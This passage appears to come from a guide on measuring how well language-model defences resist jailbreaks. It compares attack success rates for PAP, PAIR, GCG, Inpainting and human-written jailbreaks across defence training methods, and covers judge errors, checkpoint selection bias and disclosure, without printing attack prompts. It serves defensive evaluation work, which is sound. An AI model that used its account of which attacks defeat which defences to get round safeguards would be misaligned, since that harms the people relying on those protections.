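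### Counting a success by any attack

Dékány and colleagues call the same kind of worst-case measure the "at least one" ASR. If two attacks each succeed on 10% of requests, the "at least one" ASR is 10% when they succeed on the same requests and 20% when they succeed on entirely different ones. It is never lower than the ASR of the strongest single attack.

The MixAT training method rephrases about half of the harmful training requests, using 40 strategies from an attack called PAP, and adds a continuous attack to every request. One version also includes some GCG attacks. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B on 40 requests. The last ASR column covers seven attacks, including three not shown.

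| Training | PAP ASR | PAIR ASR | GCG ASR | ASR of human-written jailbreaks | At least one attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 30.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rephrased requests only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

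Here too, CAT beats MixAT under GCG but does far worse when a success by any of the attacks counts. A team that chose between them by their GCG results would pick CAT, which PAIR can jailbreak on 70% of requests.

A worst-case score still depends on which attacks are tested. Hu and colleagues retested the published Llama model trained with MixAT and GCG, and at least one attack succeeded on 77% of requests, up from 15% in the original tests. Inpainting was their only attack that succeeded on more than 4% of requests. Most of the increase must come from Inpainting, which the original tests did not include, although the requests and the judge also differed.

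Even one attack can have many settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared an attack's best setting with all its tested settings combined, across two families of attack and three models. The best setting's success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the combined rate. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same attacks, settings and number of attempts.

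More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and its errors are independent, seven attempts produce a false success on about 7% of requests, and 100 attempts on about 63%. A person should read the flagged answers before the team publishes a worst-case ASR.

### Testing with attacks left out of training

Some defences seem to generalise to familiar jailbreaks they were not trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts a small number of a model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens affect the next one. When trained only on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding GCG attacks and human-written jailbreaks to the training data changed this only slightly, to 96.58%, with almost the same over-refusal. One attack could still succeed often despite the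 high average.

The team should therefore choose a test attack that works differently from those it used in training. If it trained on GCG and chose a checkpoint with PAIR, which rephrases requests, another rephrasing attack would be a weak test. Attacks that disguise the wording of a request would be reasonable to add. Niloy and Rahaman found that such attacks had the highest overall success rate of five families and worked at least sometimes on all seven models.

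Validation on familiar material can also favour the wrong checkpoint. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write attacks for a list of goals. Its validation score and its success on new prompts for the same goals were both best after three epochs. But its success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier, and the researchers suspect that it had begun to overfit after the first epoch. This was an attacking model, but a defended one could have the same problem. It would be better to include one unfamiliar attack in validation and keep a different one for the final test. A larger validation set would not help if it contained only familiar attacks.

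Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* that attackers who adapt to a defence, or know its training history, can find weaknesses that standard tests miss.

Suppose the team in the earlier invented run tests its chosen checkpoint and the last one on 400 new harmful requests, with these results:

| Checkpoint | ASR of the validation attack | ASR of a new attack | Benign compliance |
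|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1000 (chosen) | 13% | 31% | 90% |
| Step 2000 (last) | 23% | 33% | 94% |

The chosen checkpoint is clearly more robust than the last checkpoint to the attack the team used to choose it. Against the new attack, the 2-point difference between them is smaller than its standard error of 3.3 points. If real attackers are likely to use something like the new attack, the last checkpoint may be the better product, since it is about as robust to that attack and more helpful.

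### What to disclose

Published robustness figures often lack the details readers need to interpret them. NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. Its *New Report* adds that common ways of reporting benchmark results can misstate their uncertainty.

For a model that a team chose from several checkpoints, the report should include the following:

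| Disclosure | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| ASR and benign compliance at every checkpoint | Whether robustness declined, and whether the winner stood out |
| The selection rule, when the team fixed it, and any changes | Whether the team could have fitted the rule to the results |
| The number of candidates, including mixtures and repeated runs | How large the selection bias could be |
| The prompts for training, choosing and testing | Whether the test requests were new |
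| The attacks for training, choosing and testing, with settings and attempts | Whether any test attack was new |
| Random seeds and the results of every repeat | Whether the result depends on a lucky run |
| The judge's version, instructions and threshold, with human checks | Whether scoring errors could explain the result |
| Uncertainty intervals, with comparisons on the same prompts | Whether a difference is larger than the noise |

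*The Great Pretender* (2026) found that changing the judge's threshold could move the reported ASR by up to 54 percentage points. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends using a different judge for the final evaluation from the one that guides an attack such as PAIR. It also recommends repeating the whole evaluation and reporting how much the results vary.

Evaluators can disclose what they tested without publishing working attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) aims to state which kinds of attack and harm each release covers, and to share the attack material only with authorised reviewers.

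### Judging a robustness claim

Suppose a company claims that its hardened model has an ASR of 4%, compared with 7% for a rival. According to its report, 4% was the lowest score among ten checkpoints, each tested on 100 requests, and the company did no separate test. If all ten checkpoints had a true ASR of about 8% and independent errors, the lowest score would still average about 4%. A reviewer should ask for a test on new requests before accepting that the model beats its rival.

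If the attack success rate is also 4% on 400 new requests, selection bias is no longer a concern, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 6%. The reviewer can then check the other disclosures. If the model complies with only 50% of benign requests, its low attack success rate may be due to refusing too much. If GCG was the only attack used in both training and testing, the claim applies only to GCG.

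The same checks work on DAT's results for Llama 3 8B. The 52-point gap between CAT and DAT when any success counts has a standard error of about 6 points, so neither chance nor the selection of a lucky model could plausibly explain it. The two models have equal compliance. Hu and colleagues say they tuned the settings on CAT and reused them for DAT, which should favour CAT if anything. But their appendix lists different learning rates, batch sizes and utility weights for the two models, so the training data may not account for the whole gap. The gap also depends on the Inpainting attack, which resembles DAT's training data. A reviewer can accept that the DAT model resists this kind of attack much better, but not that it would do better against a kind of attack neither model has seen.
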